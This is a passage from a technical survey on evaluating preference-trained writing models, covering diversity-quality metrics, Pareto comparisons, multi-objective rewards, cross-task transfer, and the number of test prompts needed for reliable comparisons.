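where $V$ is a story's quality and $\mathrm{Sim}$ is the similarity of the two stories, both from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1-mini supplied both judgements for stories on 100 Reddit premises.

One study compared preference-trained models with supervised fine-tuned models from the same families. The preference-trained models' stories were 2.39 standard deviations less varied when measured by dissimilarity alone, but 2.36 standard deviations higher in quality. When the measure of variety also took quality into account, the preference-trained models scored 1.54 standard deviations higher.

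The formula makes such reversals easy because it multiplies by quality twice. Suppose one policy's stories all have a quality of 0.6 and an average similarity of 0.4. They score $0.36 \times 0.6$, or about 0.22. A second policy's stories, with a quality of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.6, score $0.81 \times 0.4$, or about 0.32. The second policy would score higher until its similarity passed 0.73. The measure helps estimate how much usable variety a fixed number of samples will give, but a higher score doesn't mean that the good stories differ more from one another.

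The same study tested this for computer programs, where quality is pass or fail. Among programs that ran without errors, preference-trained models produced more duplicates than supervised ones, but so many more of their programs ran that they still produced more distinct working programs overall. A suite could do the same for stories by counting different plots only among stories above a quality threshold.

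As printed, the pairwise pass-or-fail formula for programs treats a working program and a broken one as different, so a set of identical programs would score higher if some of them broke. The formula for stories avoids this problem because a worthless story makes the product zero.

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, argue that the conflict between diversity and quality may come from using one measure of each for every task. They sort prompts into eight categories, each with its own definition of a meaningful difference:

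| Category | Example | What should differ between answers |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | The option chosen |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors 196 has | The method |
| Problem with many solutions | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The solution or method |
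| Factual enquiry | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Plot, tone, genre and similar elements |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | The viewpoint |

To test the categories, 22 annotators marked 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers as the same or different, with 15 pairs from each of seven categories. The test excluded problems with one solution because the annotators lacked the mathematics to judge them. Half of the annotators saw the definition for the category, and half followed a general instruction to mark meaningful differences. The two groups' majority votes had a correlation of 0.90, so the definitions seem close to what people already consider a meaningful difference.

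The results table gives correlations with the votes of the group that didn't see the definitions. Language-model judges that did see the definitions reached 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for differences in vocabulary. The paper's introduction ranks the three methods in the same order but gives 0.93, 0.81 and 0.67. The last two figures are slightly higher than the table's, perhaps because they come from a different version of the analysis.

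The judges' advantage over embedding distance is much less clear for creative writing. The three judges had correlations of 0.67, 0.74 and 0.87, while embedding distance had 0.79. People also agreed least on this category. Both results are uncertain with only 15 pairs, but easy cases, such as whether two answers name the same country, contribute a lot to the strong overall figure.

Jain and colleagues next used the definitions to ask models for five answers that differ in ways that suit the task. On creative prompts, ordinary sampling from Claude 4 Sonnet gave about 1.5 meaningfully different answers out of five. A general request for different responses gave 3.1, and a request that listed elements to vary, such as tone and genre, gave 4.2. On questions with one correct answer, GPT-4o gave 1.9 different answers on average after the general request, so some must have been wrong. The specific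 request kept the number of different answers to one.

When the researchers measured the variety of GPT-4o's answers by vocabulary and their quality with a general reward model, more variety went with clearly lower quality. When they used the category's own definition of diversity and scored quality with a checklist written for each prompt, the loss of quality almost disappeared. However, the checklists may be too easy to show a loss. The one for a four-line love poem covers whether the response is a poem, is about love and has four lines, so a clumsy poem and a fine one could both get full marks.

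The drawback was also more noticeable for two smaller open models, which put prompts in the right category only about half the time, compared with 82% to 86% for the commercial models. The main experiment changed prompts, not the models' parameters, so it provides little evidence about the effects of preference training. In exploratory training runs with DPO and GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter model, meaningful diversity held steady or sometimes rose.

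Both studies show that a general diversity score can exaggerate how much diversity is lost when writing improves. Neither shows that stories lose no diversity, and stories are where people agree least about which differences are meaningful. The eight categories also leave out most of the suite. When Jain and colleagues matched the categories to common uses of ChatGPT, arguments and summaries fell into a broad writing group that spans three categories, so a team that tests summaries has to define for itself what counts as a useful difference.

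### Creativity and density

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a conceptual paper with no experiments, sorts tasks by what people want from them. Variety in a model's answers is welcome when a user wants ideas or when the model describes people from different groups, but it is a fault when the user wants a correct fact or when a safety rule should apply every time. One request can combine these aims. Someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain needs a range of treatments, but the facts about drug interactions should be the same in every answer.

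Dhingra also distinguishes levels of variation. Two programs can use different code but compute the same result. Similarly, two summaries of the council report can differ in wording but should not give different repair costs. Two essays against closure can rely on different reasons, as long as both report the fall in visits correctly.

Creativity and information density necessarily conflict in the choice of facts. The council report has five key facts, so there is only one way to choose them if a summary includes all five, but there are five ways if it includes four and ten if it includes three. Complete summaries can therefore differ in wording and order, but not in which key facts they include.

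Measurement can make the conflict between variety and completeness look worse than it is. Five complete summaries of the same report should have similar meanings, so a diversity metric based on embedding distance would score them as repetitive. If a team rewarded that distance in training, the model could increase it by leaving a different fact out of each summary. For summaries, a suite can report variety of wording separately and drop variety of content as a goal.

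Within a single text, creativity and information density necessarily conflict only when the word limit is tight. Stating the source's five key facts takes about 33 words, which leaves 27 words for characters and events in a 60-word story and 267 in a 300-word story. Density measured by key facts doesn't apply to stories written without a source, and a score based on names per word would be higher for a story with many characters than for one with a long, well-written conversation.

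There is little direct evidence about how training affects these trade-offs. The closest example in Dhingra's survey of conflicts cites work in which methods that suppress uncertainty to make models more factual also made their writing less creative. By contrast, Sun and colleagues tested a curiosity reward on Reddit summaries and found that it made the wording more varied while the reward model's score rose slightly. Neither study measured density, so it is still unknown whether training for dense summaries makes stories duller.

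### Density and structure

Structuring an argument takes words that could otherwise carry more information. In the library essay, the sentence about people who can't visit on weekdays adds no fact from the council's report, but without it the evidence doesn't support the premise. Deleting it would raise the density but weaken the argument. Under a tight word limit, structure and density necessarily conflict, because a writer has to choose between adding another fact and connecting the existing ones.

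A density score can also penalise necessary words. Suppose a summary states four facts in 40 words, a density of 1.0 facts per ten words. Adding four words such as "because" and "although" to show how the facts relate lowers the density to 0.9, even if readers find the new version clearer. Coverage wouldn't change, so reporting it alongside density would show that the summary had lost no facts.

Training can push a policy past the point where adding content makes its summaries more useful. In an OpenAI project, one over-optimised summary of a Reddit post was packed with content but ungrammatical, although other summaries were both informative and readable.

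The best evidence that density itself harms structure is the Chain of Density experiment, where GPT-4's coherence ratings fell as each rewrite added more names and details. But the repeated rewriting may also have caused the decline. Each rewrite fits new material into an existing text, and Singh and colleagues found that staged additions damaged structure even when the final requirements were the same. A team could separate the two causes by giving the model every detail at the start and asking for one summary at the final density. If that summary were more coherent than the last rewrite, the rewriting would be the cause.

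### Choosing between methods

Once a suite has separate scores, someone has to decide which method is better overall. Here are invented win rates for four methods against the same original model:

| Method | Story | Summary | Argument | Mean | Worst task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 45 | 60 | 58.3 | 45 |
| B | 57 | 56 | 58 | 57.0 | 56 |
| C | 62 | 50 | 58 | 56.7 | 50 |
| D | 55 | 44 | 57 | 52.0 | 44 |

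One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. A, B and C all dominate D, so a team can drop D whatever its priorities. A is better than B on stories and arguments but worse on summaries, so neither dominates the other. The Pareto front is the set of methods that no other method dominates, here A, B and C. Choosing among them requires judging how much each task matters.

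The mean gives every task the same weight, and method A has the highest mean. But the mean hides A's 45% on summaries, which means that A writes worse summaries than the original model. Method B has the highest worst-task score and is the only method that beats the original on all three tasks. The worst-task score suits a general writing assistant whose users would notice a failure on any task, but it ignores improvements on every task except the weakest.

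A weighted mean allows for other priorities. If summaries have weight $w$ and the other two tasks share the rest equally, the scores are

$$A: 65 - 20w, \qquad B: 57.5 - 1.5w$$

and they are equal when $w = 7.5/18.5$, or about 0.41. A team that gives summaries more than 41% of the weight should choose B. Reporting this crossover tells readers more than the winner under a single set of weights, because they can compare it with their own priorities.

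Whatever the weights, either A or B has a higher weighted mean than C, because the averages of A's and B's scores on the three tasks (63.5, 50.5 and 59) are all higher than C's scores. Yet C is the only method that scores at least 60% on stories and is no worse than the original on summaries. A team with those two minimum requirements would want C, but would not find it by comparing only weighted means.

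Multiplying scores is another way to penalise a weak one. Singh and colleagues combine two of their measures as

$$\mathrm{CI} = A \times \frac{S-1}{4}$$

where $A$ is the share of requirements met and $S$ is the structure score from 1 to 5. They call this Creative Integrity. Its average fell from 0.488 with full instructions to 0.347 with staged ones, a loss of 29%. The loss was 12% for Gemma 4 12B and 55% for Granite 4 H Tiny. Originality isn't part of the formula, so a policy that wrote the same tidy story every time could still score well. A product doesn't always favour the balanced method either. Multiplying the three win rates gives 0.189 for A and 0.185 for B.

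With 200 prompts per task, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the two methods' results are independent, A's 1.3-point lead on the mean has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so it could easily be chance. B's 11-point lead on summaries has a standard error of 5 and is less likely to be chance. Random error also tends to make the worst-task score too low for methods that perform about equally well on every task. If a method's true win rate were 57% on all three tasks, the lowest of its three measured rates would average about 54%.

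### Training for several goals

The same choices arise earlier, when a team decides what to reward. The simplest approach adds the rewards together:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k \lambda_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward for goal $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is its weight. Rewards with equal weights can still affect training unequally. If a creativity reward varies by two points across a policy's outputs and a density reward by half a point, the creativity reward has about four times as much effect. Putting the rewards on a common scale helps, but each set of weights still needs its own training run.

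*Rewarded Soups*, by Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023), avoids most of those runs. It fine-tunes one copy of a model for each reward, all from the same starting point, then averages the copies' parameters:

$$\theta = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{story}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{summary}}$$

Changing $\lambda$ produces a range of policies from two training runs, and testing them all traces an approximate Pareto front. The tests are necessary because averaging two sets of parameters doesn't average their win rates. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) and *EvoPref* (2026) belong to the same line of work. *EvoPref* uses evolutionary optimisation, which keeps a population of candidates, varies them and selects the better ones.

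The goal can also change with the prompt. DARLING, a variant of GRPO, multiplies the reward for each output by how different that output is from the others in its group. Jain and colleagues replaced its general measure of difference with their category definitions. For questions with one correct answer, they multiplied the reward by one minus the difference, so that outputs that agreed earned more. In preliminary experiments, this increased meaningful diversity more than the original method did, and reduced diversity where the answer should stay the same.

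A team can also choose a policy for each task. Using A for stories and arguments and B for summaries gives win rates of 70, 56 and 60, which dominates both methods. The system then has to recognise the task, but story and summary requests should be easier to tell apart than some of the eight categories. Separate policies can't resolve a conflict within a single text, such as a 200-word essay that has to summarise the council's reasons and leave room to answer them.

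## Testing whether a method works beyond one task

A method can work on every task when a team retrains the model on each one separately, but training a model to write stories can still make its summaries worse. A suite therefore needs to test both whether the method works on each task and how training on one task affects performance on the others.

### A table of training tasks and test tasks

One experiment can answer both questions. The team makes three copies of a model, trains each copy on a different task, and tests every copy on all three tasks. Here are invented win rates against the starting model:

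| Trained on | Stories | Summaries | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | **64** | 43 | 57 |
| Summaries | 49 | **62** | 52 |
| Arguments | 55 | 50 | **60** |
| *Equal mix of all three* | 60 | 58 | 58 |
| *Nothing, but prompted to write longer texts* | 57 | 42 | 55 |

The bold cells show that the procedure works when the team retrains it on each task. The other cells in the top three rows show transfer. Training on stories made summaries worse, and training on summaries did little for the other two tasks.

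The two rows in italics are controls. The mixed policy shows what one model can achieve when it is trained on every task. The longer-text control shows how much of a score could come from writing more. The untrained model reached 55% on arguments just by writing more, so the story policy's 57% may not reflect a transfer of writing skill.

Comparisons down a column are the safest, since every policy in it faces the same prompts and the same scorer. Comparisons along a row are harder to interpret because the starting model may be easier to beat on one task than on another. One way to put the cells on a common scale is to divide the transferred gain by the gain from training on the test task itself:

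$$\mathrm{transfer}_{i\to j} = \frac{w_{ij}-50}{w_{jj}-50}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the win rate of the policy trained on task $i$ and tested on task $j$. From stories to arguments, this gives 7/10, or 70%. The ratio is very imprecise when the gains are small. With 400 prompts per cell, the 95% interval for that 70% runs from roughly 10% to 130%.

### Controls

Differences between the rows should come from the training task and nothing else, so the team has to hold several things equal:

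| Hold equal | How | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Copy one checkpoint for every row | One copy may already have been better at stories |
| Data and compute | Use the same number of preference pairs and training steps | One policy may improve more because it trained for longer |
| Tuning effort | Try the same number of settings on each task | The method may look best on the task where someone tuned it for weeks |
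| Drift | Compare policies at a similar KL divergence from the start | A policy that moved further may show more transfer and more damage |
| Scorer | Use one scorer for a whole column, and never one that supplied a training reward | The policy may have learned that scorer's errors |

Giving each task equal training data is hard because output lengths differ. A 1,000-word story contains many times more tokens than a 40-word summary, so the same number of pairs gives a policy trained on stories far more text. A team can match the number of pairs or the number of tokens, but usually not both, and should report the one it didn't match.

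The team should also choose each policy's settings and stopping point using only validation prompts from the training task. If it picks the story checkpoint that writes the best summaries, the transfer result will be too high. Shared source material causes a similar problem. An argument policy that trained on essays about the council report has already practised selecting facts from it, so the summary test needs other reports.

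To claim that one method transfers better than another, the team needs a separate table for each method. Training each of the two methods three times on each of the three tasks takes 18 runs. Testing every resulting policy on 400 prompts per task, with each pair of outputs judged in both orders, requires 43,200 judgements. This amount of work probably explains why most published work fills in only part of the table.

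### The same procedure on different tasks

Ye and Benton ran one training procedure on short stories and on plans for AI alignment experiments. The procedure is designed to need little expert judgement. An expert writes assessments of a few outputs, and a weaker model uses them to reward the many thousands of outputs that training requires. In both cases, a stronger language model stood in for the expert.

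In the rubric version, a strong model reads ten assessments and writes a rubric for the weaker judge. For stories, the researchers generated 20 rubrics, kept the three that agreed best with the expert, and trained in rounds of 50 steps. After each round, the expert scored 100 new outputs. If the scores had clearly fallen, the researchers collected new assessments and wrote new rubrics.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

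$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{s_{\text{method}} - s_{\text{start}}}{s_{\text{expert}} - s_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{start}}$ is the score before training, and $s_{\text{expert}}$ is the score after training directly on the expert's marks, which would be too expensive with real experts.

| Source of the reward | Stories, by Qwen3-8B | Research plans, by Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
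| Weak judge with rubrics | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Weak judge fine-tuned on the expert's assessments | About 80% to 100% | 100% |

Rubrics recovered about the same share of the gap on both tasks, but they helped only with stories. On stories, where the full gap was 39 points, the gain was about 14 points with rubrics and 3 without them. On research plans, where the full gap was 18 points, the gain was about 6 points with rubrics and 7 without them.

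The model and the task changed together, so the cause is unclear. Haiku may already have judged well enough without a rubric, which is close to Ye and Benton's explanation, or research plans may be easier to grade than stories. Training Qwen on research plans and Haiku on stories would separate these explanations. The researchers also ran each method only once or twice, and runs with identical data differed noticeably, so the difference between 35% and 39% may not be real.

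There is stronger evidence that fine-tuning the judge works beyond one task. It recovered the whole gap on research plans with a tenth of the expert samples, and on stories with a third. But the same expert model supplied both the assessments and the final scores, so some of each gain could come from a closer fit to how that model scores.

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained policies on three tasks, starting from the same 27-billion-parameter model each time: writing a missing section of a scientific paper, continuing a published story, and writing a section of a Wikipedia article. Each output had to be about as long as the human original. On the paper sections, ordinary language-model judges preferred model-written text to the human original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. The researchers therefore revised the instructions for generating rubrics until the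 rubrics scored expert human writing above model writing, then used the rubrics as rewards for GRPO.

A judge that took no part in training scored the results on a scale where the human text gets 10:

| Task | Before | After | Points gained | Share of the distance to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 1.5 | 79% |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 75% |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 18% |

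The procedure raised the score on every task, but how evenly it worked across tasks depends on how the gain is measured. The gain on paper sections was similar to the gain on Wikipedia sections in points, but similar to the gain on stories as a share of the distance. The result for paper sections isn't fully comparable with the others, because that policy had two rounds of training instead of one and its score is the lowest from three sets of rubrics.

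The trained policy outscored every other model in the test on stories, including Claude Opus 5, which scored 6.8, but it was far behind GPT-5.6, which scored 8.9, on Wikipedia sections. Li and colleagues attribute the weak Wikipedia result partly to the model that judged outputs during training. The same model was an adequate judge for the other two tasks, so a procedure that includes a judge may need a different one for each task.

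In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained policy's paper sections to the original model's by 16 to 2, and its stories by 19 to 1. The 95% intervals for these win rates are about 65% to 99% and 75% to 100%. These results are good evidence of improvement on both tasks, at least to the researchers' taste, but weak evidence of which task improved more.

One result shows that a gain can be narrow even within a task. After the first round of training on paper sections, the score on the rubrics used in training rose from 8.1 to 11.0, but the score on a second set of rubrics for the same task fell from 10.4 to 7.0. A second round that trained on both sets brought the second score back to 10.4. On a third set, which the researchers kept for testing, the score rose from 8.4 to 9.6 over the two rounds.

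The main results test each policy only on the kind of text it trained on, so they fill in only the diagonal of the table. The story policy's results give some reason to expect side effects on other kinds of text. Its average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human stories, and sentences that long would be a nuisance in a summary. Adding a reward for matching measurable features of the human text, such as sentence length, brought the average down to 20 words without lowering the rubric score.

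### A trained policy on new material

Test prompts can differ from training prompts to varying degrees. Prompts from the same source as the training data are in-distribution. Out-of-distribution prompts can involve the same task with a new source, such as news articles instead of Reddit posts, or a different task.

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early test with a new source in their 2020 summarisation study. They used policies they had trained on Reddit posts to summarise CNN/DailyMail articles, with no further training. Labellers rated the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries almost as highly as those of a same-sized model fine-tuned on news summaries, but the two were hard to compare directly because the policy's summaries were only about half as long.

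In 2023, Kirk and colleagues systematically compared how well supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and best-of-N sampling generalise to unfamiliar prompts. They trained summarisation models on Reddit posts and tested them on news articles, and they tested instruction-following models on new and harder instructions. RLHF generalised better than supervised fine-tuning. Because they trained separate models for summarisation and instruction following, the study covers new sources and harder prompts but doesn't test whether training on one task transfers to the other.

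Janiak and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on general instructions and safety examples, then used 1,311 TL;DR posts only as a test. Summarisation requests made up only about 0.7% of the instruction data, and most were for formal articles. The study compares PPO, DPO and ORPO with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single outputs labelled desirable or undesirable instead of pairs. It measures factuality, conciseness, diversity, safety and proactivity (whether a refusal of a harmful request also offers a safe alternative), but it doesn't measure safety or proactivity on TL;DR.

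For most qualities, a 70-billion-parameter judge decides whether an output is better than, equal to or worse than a reference answer. The share that are better or equal is the win-tie rate (WTR), and the generalisation gap is

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{gen}} = \mathrm{WTR}_{\mathrm{ID}} - \mathrm{WTR}_{\mathrm{OOD}}$$

where ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution. A gap near zero means that the policy did about as well on the new prompts as on familiar ones. These are the conciseness results at a low sampling temperature:

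| Method | In-distribution | TL;DR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (the starting model) | 0.663 | 0.538 | 0.125 |
| PPO | 0.642 | 0.543 | 0.099 |
| ORPO | 0.650 | 0.537 | 0.113 |
| DPO | 0.490 | 0.541 | −0.051 |
| KTO | 0.430 | 0.544 | −0.114 |
| Best of 16 samples | 0.601 | 0.291 | 0.310 |

The first five methods' scores on TL;DR differ by less than the standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Janiak and colleagues single out DPO and KTO for their performance on summaries, and the gaps seem to support this, but those gaps are negative because DPO and KTO do badly on familiar prompts. A policy can always improve its gap by getting worse at the task it trained on.

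Subtracting the starting model's score on each set of prompts makes this visible:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{change}} = \left(\mathrm{WTR}_{\mathrm{ID}} - \mathrm{WTR}_{\mathrm{ID}}^{\mathrm{start}}\right) - \left(\mathrm{WTR}_{\mathrm{OOD}} - \mathrm{WTR}_{\mathrm{OOD}}^{\mathrm{start}}\right)$$

KTO training made answers to instructions much wordier (a change of −0.233 in conciseness) but hardly affected the conciseness of summaries (0.006). It is clearer to report the two changes separately.

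Best-of-16 sampling failed on the new task in a different way. It picks one of the starting model's own summaries, so the fall from 0.538 to 0.291 means that the reward model scored the wordier ones higher. PPO's summaries stayed as concise as before. PPO used the same reward model, but only on training prompts, whereas best-of-N sampling applies it directly to the new task.

Another problem with the factuality gap for TL;DR is that the two scores being compared come from different scorers. The judge rated answers to instructions, while a classifier that detects unsupported claims rated the summaries. All the methods scored 0.82 or 0.83 on the classifier. Because the scales differ, subtracting one score from the other doesn't show whether a policy became more or less accurate.

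The gap is more useful when policies score similarly on familiar instructions and the scorer stays the same. At the higher temperature, DPO and PPO had similar factuality on familiar instructions (0.765 and 0.776). On AlpacaEval, a different set of 805 instructions, DPO scored 0.662 and PPO 0.589. That difference is about three standard errors, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't fully explain it.

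Other results in the study are open to doubt. The judge agreed with human annotators on only 63.2% of conciseness labels. The error rates in a separate table imply an in-distribution conciseness of 0.31 for PPO instead of 0.64, perhaps because that table describes a different PPO model. The starting model had no safety training, so the safety gains over it reflect both the methods and new data.

LLaMA-7B dates from early 2023, and newer models may transfer differently because they start with far more instruction training. The same researchers repeated part of the study with Qwen2, leaving out PPO. On AlpacaEval, the factuality gap for supervised fine-tuning was 0.135 with LLaMA and −0.133 with Qwen2. The ranking of methods by gap therefore seems to depend on the base model.

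### Training on a mixture

*COIG-Writer* (Li, Ying, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tests how much general data to mix with specialised training data. The researchers collected 1,665 Chinese texts in 51 genres, each with a prompt that could have produced it and an account of the decisions a writer might have made. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on this data plus different amounts of general data, half in Chinese and half in English. Four evaluators compared the outputs with those of a model trained on 20,000 general examples alone.

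| General examples added | Win rate on Chinese prompts | Win rate on English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 23.5% |
| 2,000 | 42.2% | 30.0% |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 42.2% |
| 20,000 | 62.8% | 46.5% |

The researchers conclude that creative data needs about twelve general examples for each creative one. But the total training data also grows, from 1,665 examples to 21,665, while the rival model always has 20,000. The smaller mixtures may lose only because they contain too little data. Keeping the total at 20,000 and varying the creative share would test the effect of the ratio alone.

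The last row provides a test of transfer between languages. With 204 Chinese prompts, the 95% interval is 56% to 69%, so the creative data clearly helped in Chinese. With 353 English prompts, the interval is 41% to 52%, which is compatible with some harm or a very small benefit. The difference between the languages is about 16 points, give or take 8. (*COIG-Writer* gives the difference as 89.26 points in its abstract, which doesn't match its own results.)

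The model trained only on the creative data answered 12% of English prompts in Chinese, and adding the 20,000 general examples reduced this to about 1%. The researchers also suggest that general English data may already contain enough creative writing to make the extra creative examples matter less. Even in Chinese, the evaluators saw no difference in quality on instruction manuals and proposals.

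Zhi and colleagues trained one policy on 5,400 prompts in four categories: code, factual questions, text transformation and creative writing. Their method, SPARD, adjusts the weights of both the categories and the rewards. Across seven benchmarks, the Qwen2.5 version averaged 50.03 with SPARD and 48.46 with fixed weights. The corresponding averages for Qwen3-8B were 63.69 and 62.17.

Both versions beat fixed weights on six of the seven benchmarks and did slightly worse on WildBench, a set of requests from real users. Some of the individual gains are weak evidence. The Qwen2.5 version's largest gain, 3 points on GPQA-Diamond, amounts to six more correct answers on a test of 198 difficult science questions.

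These results show that one policy can improve in several areas at once when its training covers all of them. They don't show whether training in one area helped another, because every policy was trained on all four categories. To test that, the team could train four more policies, each with one category's prompts replaced by extra prompts from the other three. If creative writing scores stayed high without any creative writing prompts, much of the gain would have come from training on the other categories.

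Including a category in the training data doesn't guarantee improvement in it either. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers from the same data lowered the Qwen2.5 model's creative writing score by about 6 points.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Most of these comparisons involve small differences, so the number of test prompts matters. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured win rate.

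Ye and Benton's story test had 150 prompts. With that many, a win rate of 55% has a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 63%, so the policy might be no better than the baseline. At the same win rate, the test would need about 380 prompts for the interval to exclude 50%.

Even 380 prompts give only about a 50% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, because the measured rate will fall below 55% about half the time, and the confidence interval will then include 50%. Raising the chance of detection to 80% takes about 780 prompts.

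Comparing gains on two tasks takes more again, because both win rates are uncertain:

| Question | Prompts for a 50% chance of a clear answer | Prompts for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Is a true win rate of 55% above 50%? | 380 | 780 |
| Is a true 60% on stories higher than a true 55% on summaries? | 750 per task | 1,530 per task |

Checking each task separately, without this comparison, can be misleading. Suppose a policy wins on 60% of 200 story prompts and 55% of 200 summary prompts. The interval for stories excludes 50% and the interval for summaries doesn't, so the method seems to work only on stories. But the difference between the tasks is 5 points, with an interval of nearly 10 points either way, so the method could be equally good at both or better at summaries.

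Claims that training did no harm need the same care. If the story policy wins exactly half of 400 summary prompts, its true win rate could still be as low as 45%. The team would need about 1,070 prompts to rule out a loss of more than 3 points. It is better to decide in advance how much damage to summaries would matter, then choose enough prompts to detect it.

### Paired prompts and repeated runs

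Giving every policy the same prompts makes comparisons within a task more precise. Some prompts are harder for everyone, and taking the difference on each prompt removes much of that variation. If $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ are the standard deviations of two policies' scores and $\rho$ is their correlation across prompts, the standard error of the average difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_b}{n}}$$

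Suppose both standard deviations are 1 point and the correlation is 0.6. On 150 shared prompts, the standard error is 0.07 points. If each policy had its own set of prompts, each set would need 375 prompts for the same precision.

Pairing helps when comparing the story policy with the argument policy on the same summaries, but not when comparing a gain on stories with a gain on summaries, because the two tasks share no prompts. Related prompts within a task also provide less information than the same number of independent prompts. If 300 summary prompts come from 100 reports, the team should treat the reports as the independent units.

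More prompts can't correct for an unusual training run. Two runs of the same method can produce different policies because the order of the data and the sampled outputs differ. If the policies' true win rates have a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, and the team tests each of $k$ runs on $m$ different prompts, then

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 \approx \frac{s^2}{k} + \frac{w(1-w)}{km}$$

where $w$ is the average win rate. Suppose $s$ is 3 points. One run tested on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 3.4 points, and no number of further prompts could bring it below 3. Five runs tested on 200 prompts each use the same number of judgements but have a standard error of about 2.1 points. With only five runs, the interval should also be wider than 1.96 standard errors (up to 2.78), because the team has to estimate the variation between runs from so few.

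Janiak and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling the test prompts 1,000 times. Those intervals show how much the results might change with other prompts, but not with another training run. A team with only one training run per task can still say which of its policies is better, but has much weaker grounds for saying which method is better.

### Testing many cells

Testing every cell of a three-by-three table takes nine tests. If training had no effect anywhere and the tests were independent, there would still be a 37% chance that at least one cell looked significant at the usual 5% level. This chance grows with the number of comparisons. Janiak and colleagues report 156 gaps across all methods, qualities, test sets and temperatures, so a few would probably look striking even if the methods generalised equally well.

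The simplest correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With nine tests, the interval has to extend 2.77 standard errors either way instead of 1.96, and excluding 50% at a measured win rate of 55% takes about 760 prompts per cell instead of 380. The team can reduce the number of prompts needed by naming its main comparisons before it sees any results. For the library policy, the two main comparisons are the effects of story training on summaries and on arguments. The team can still use the other cells to find questions for a later experiment.

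The right correction for multiple tests also depends on the claim. If a team will announce success when any one of three tasks improves, it has three chances of a false positive and needs the correction. If it claims that the method improves all three, every test has to succeed, and the ordinary 5% level is strict enough. The main risk is then missing a real effect. With an 80% chance of detecting the gain on each task, three independent tests all succeed only 51% of the time. If the true win rate is 55% on every task, raising the chance that all three succeed to 80% takes about 1,160 prompts per task.
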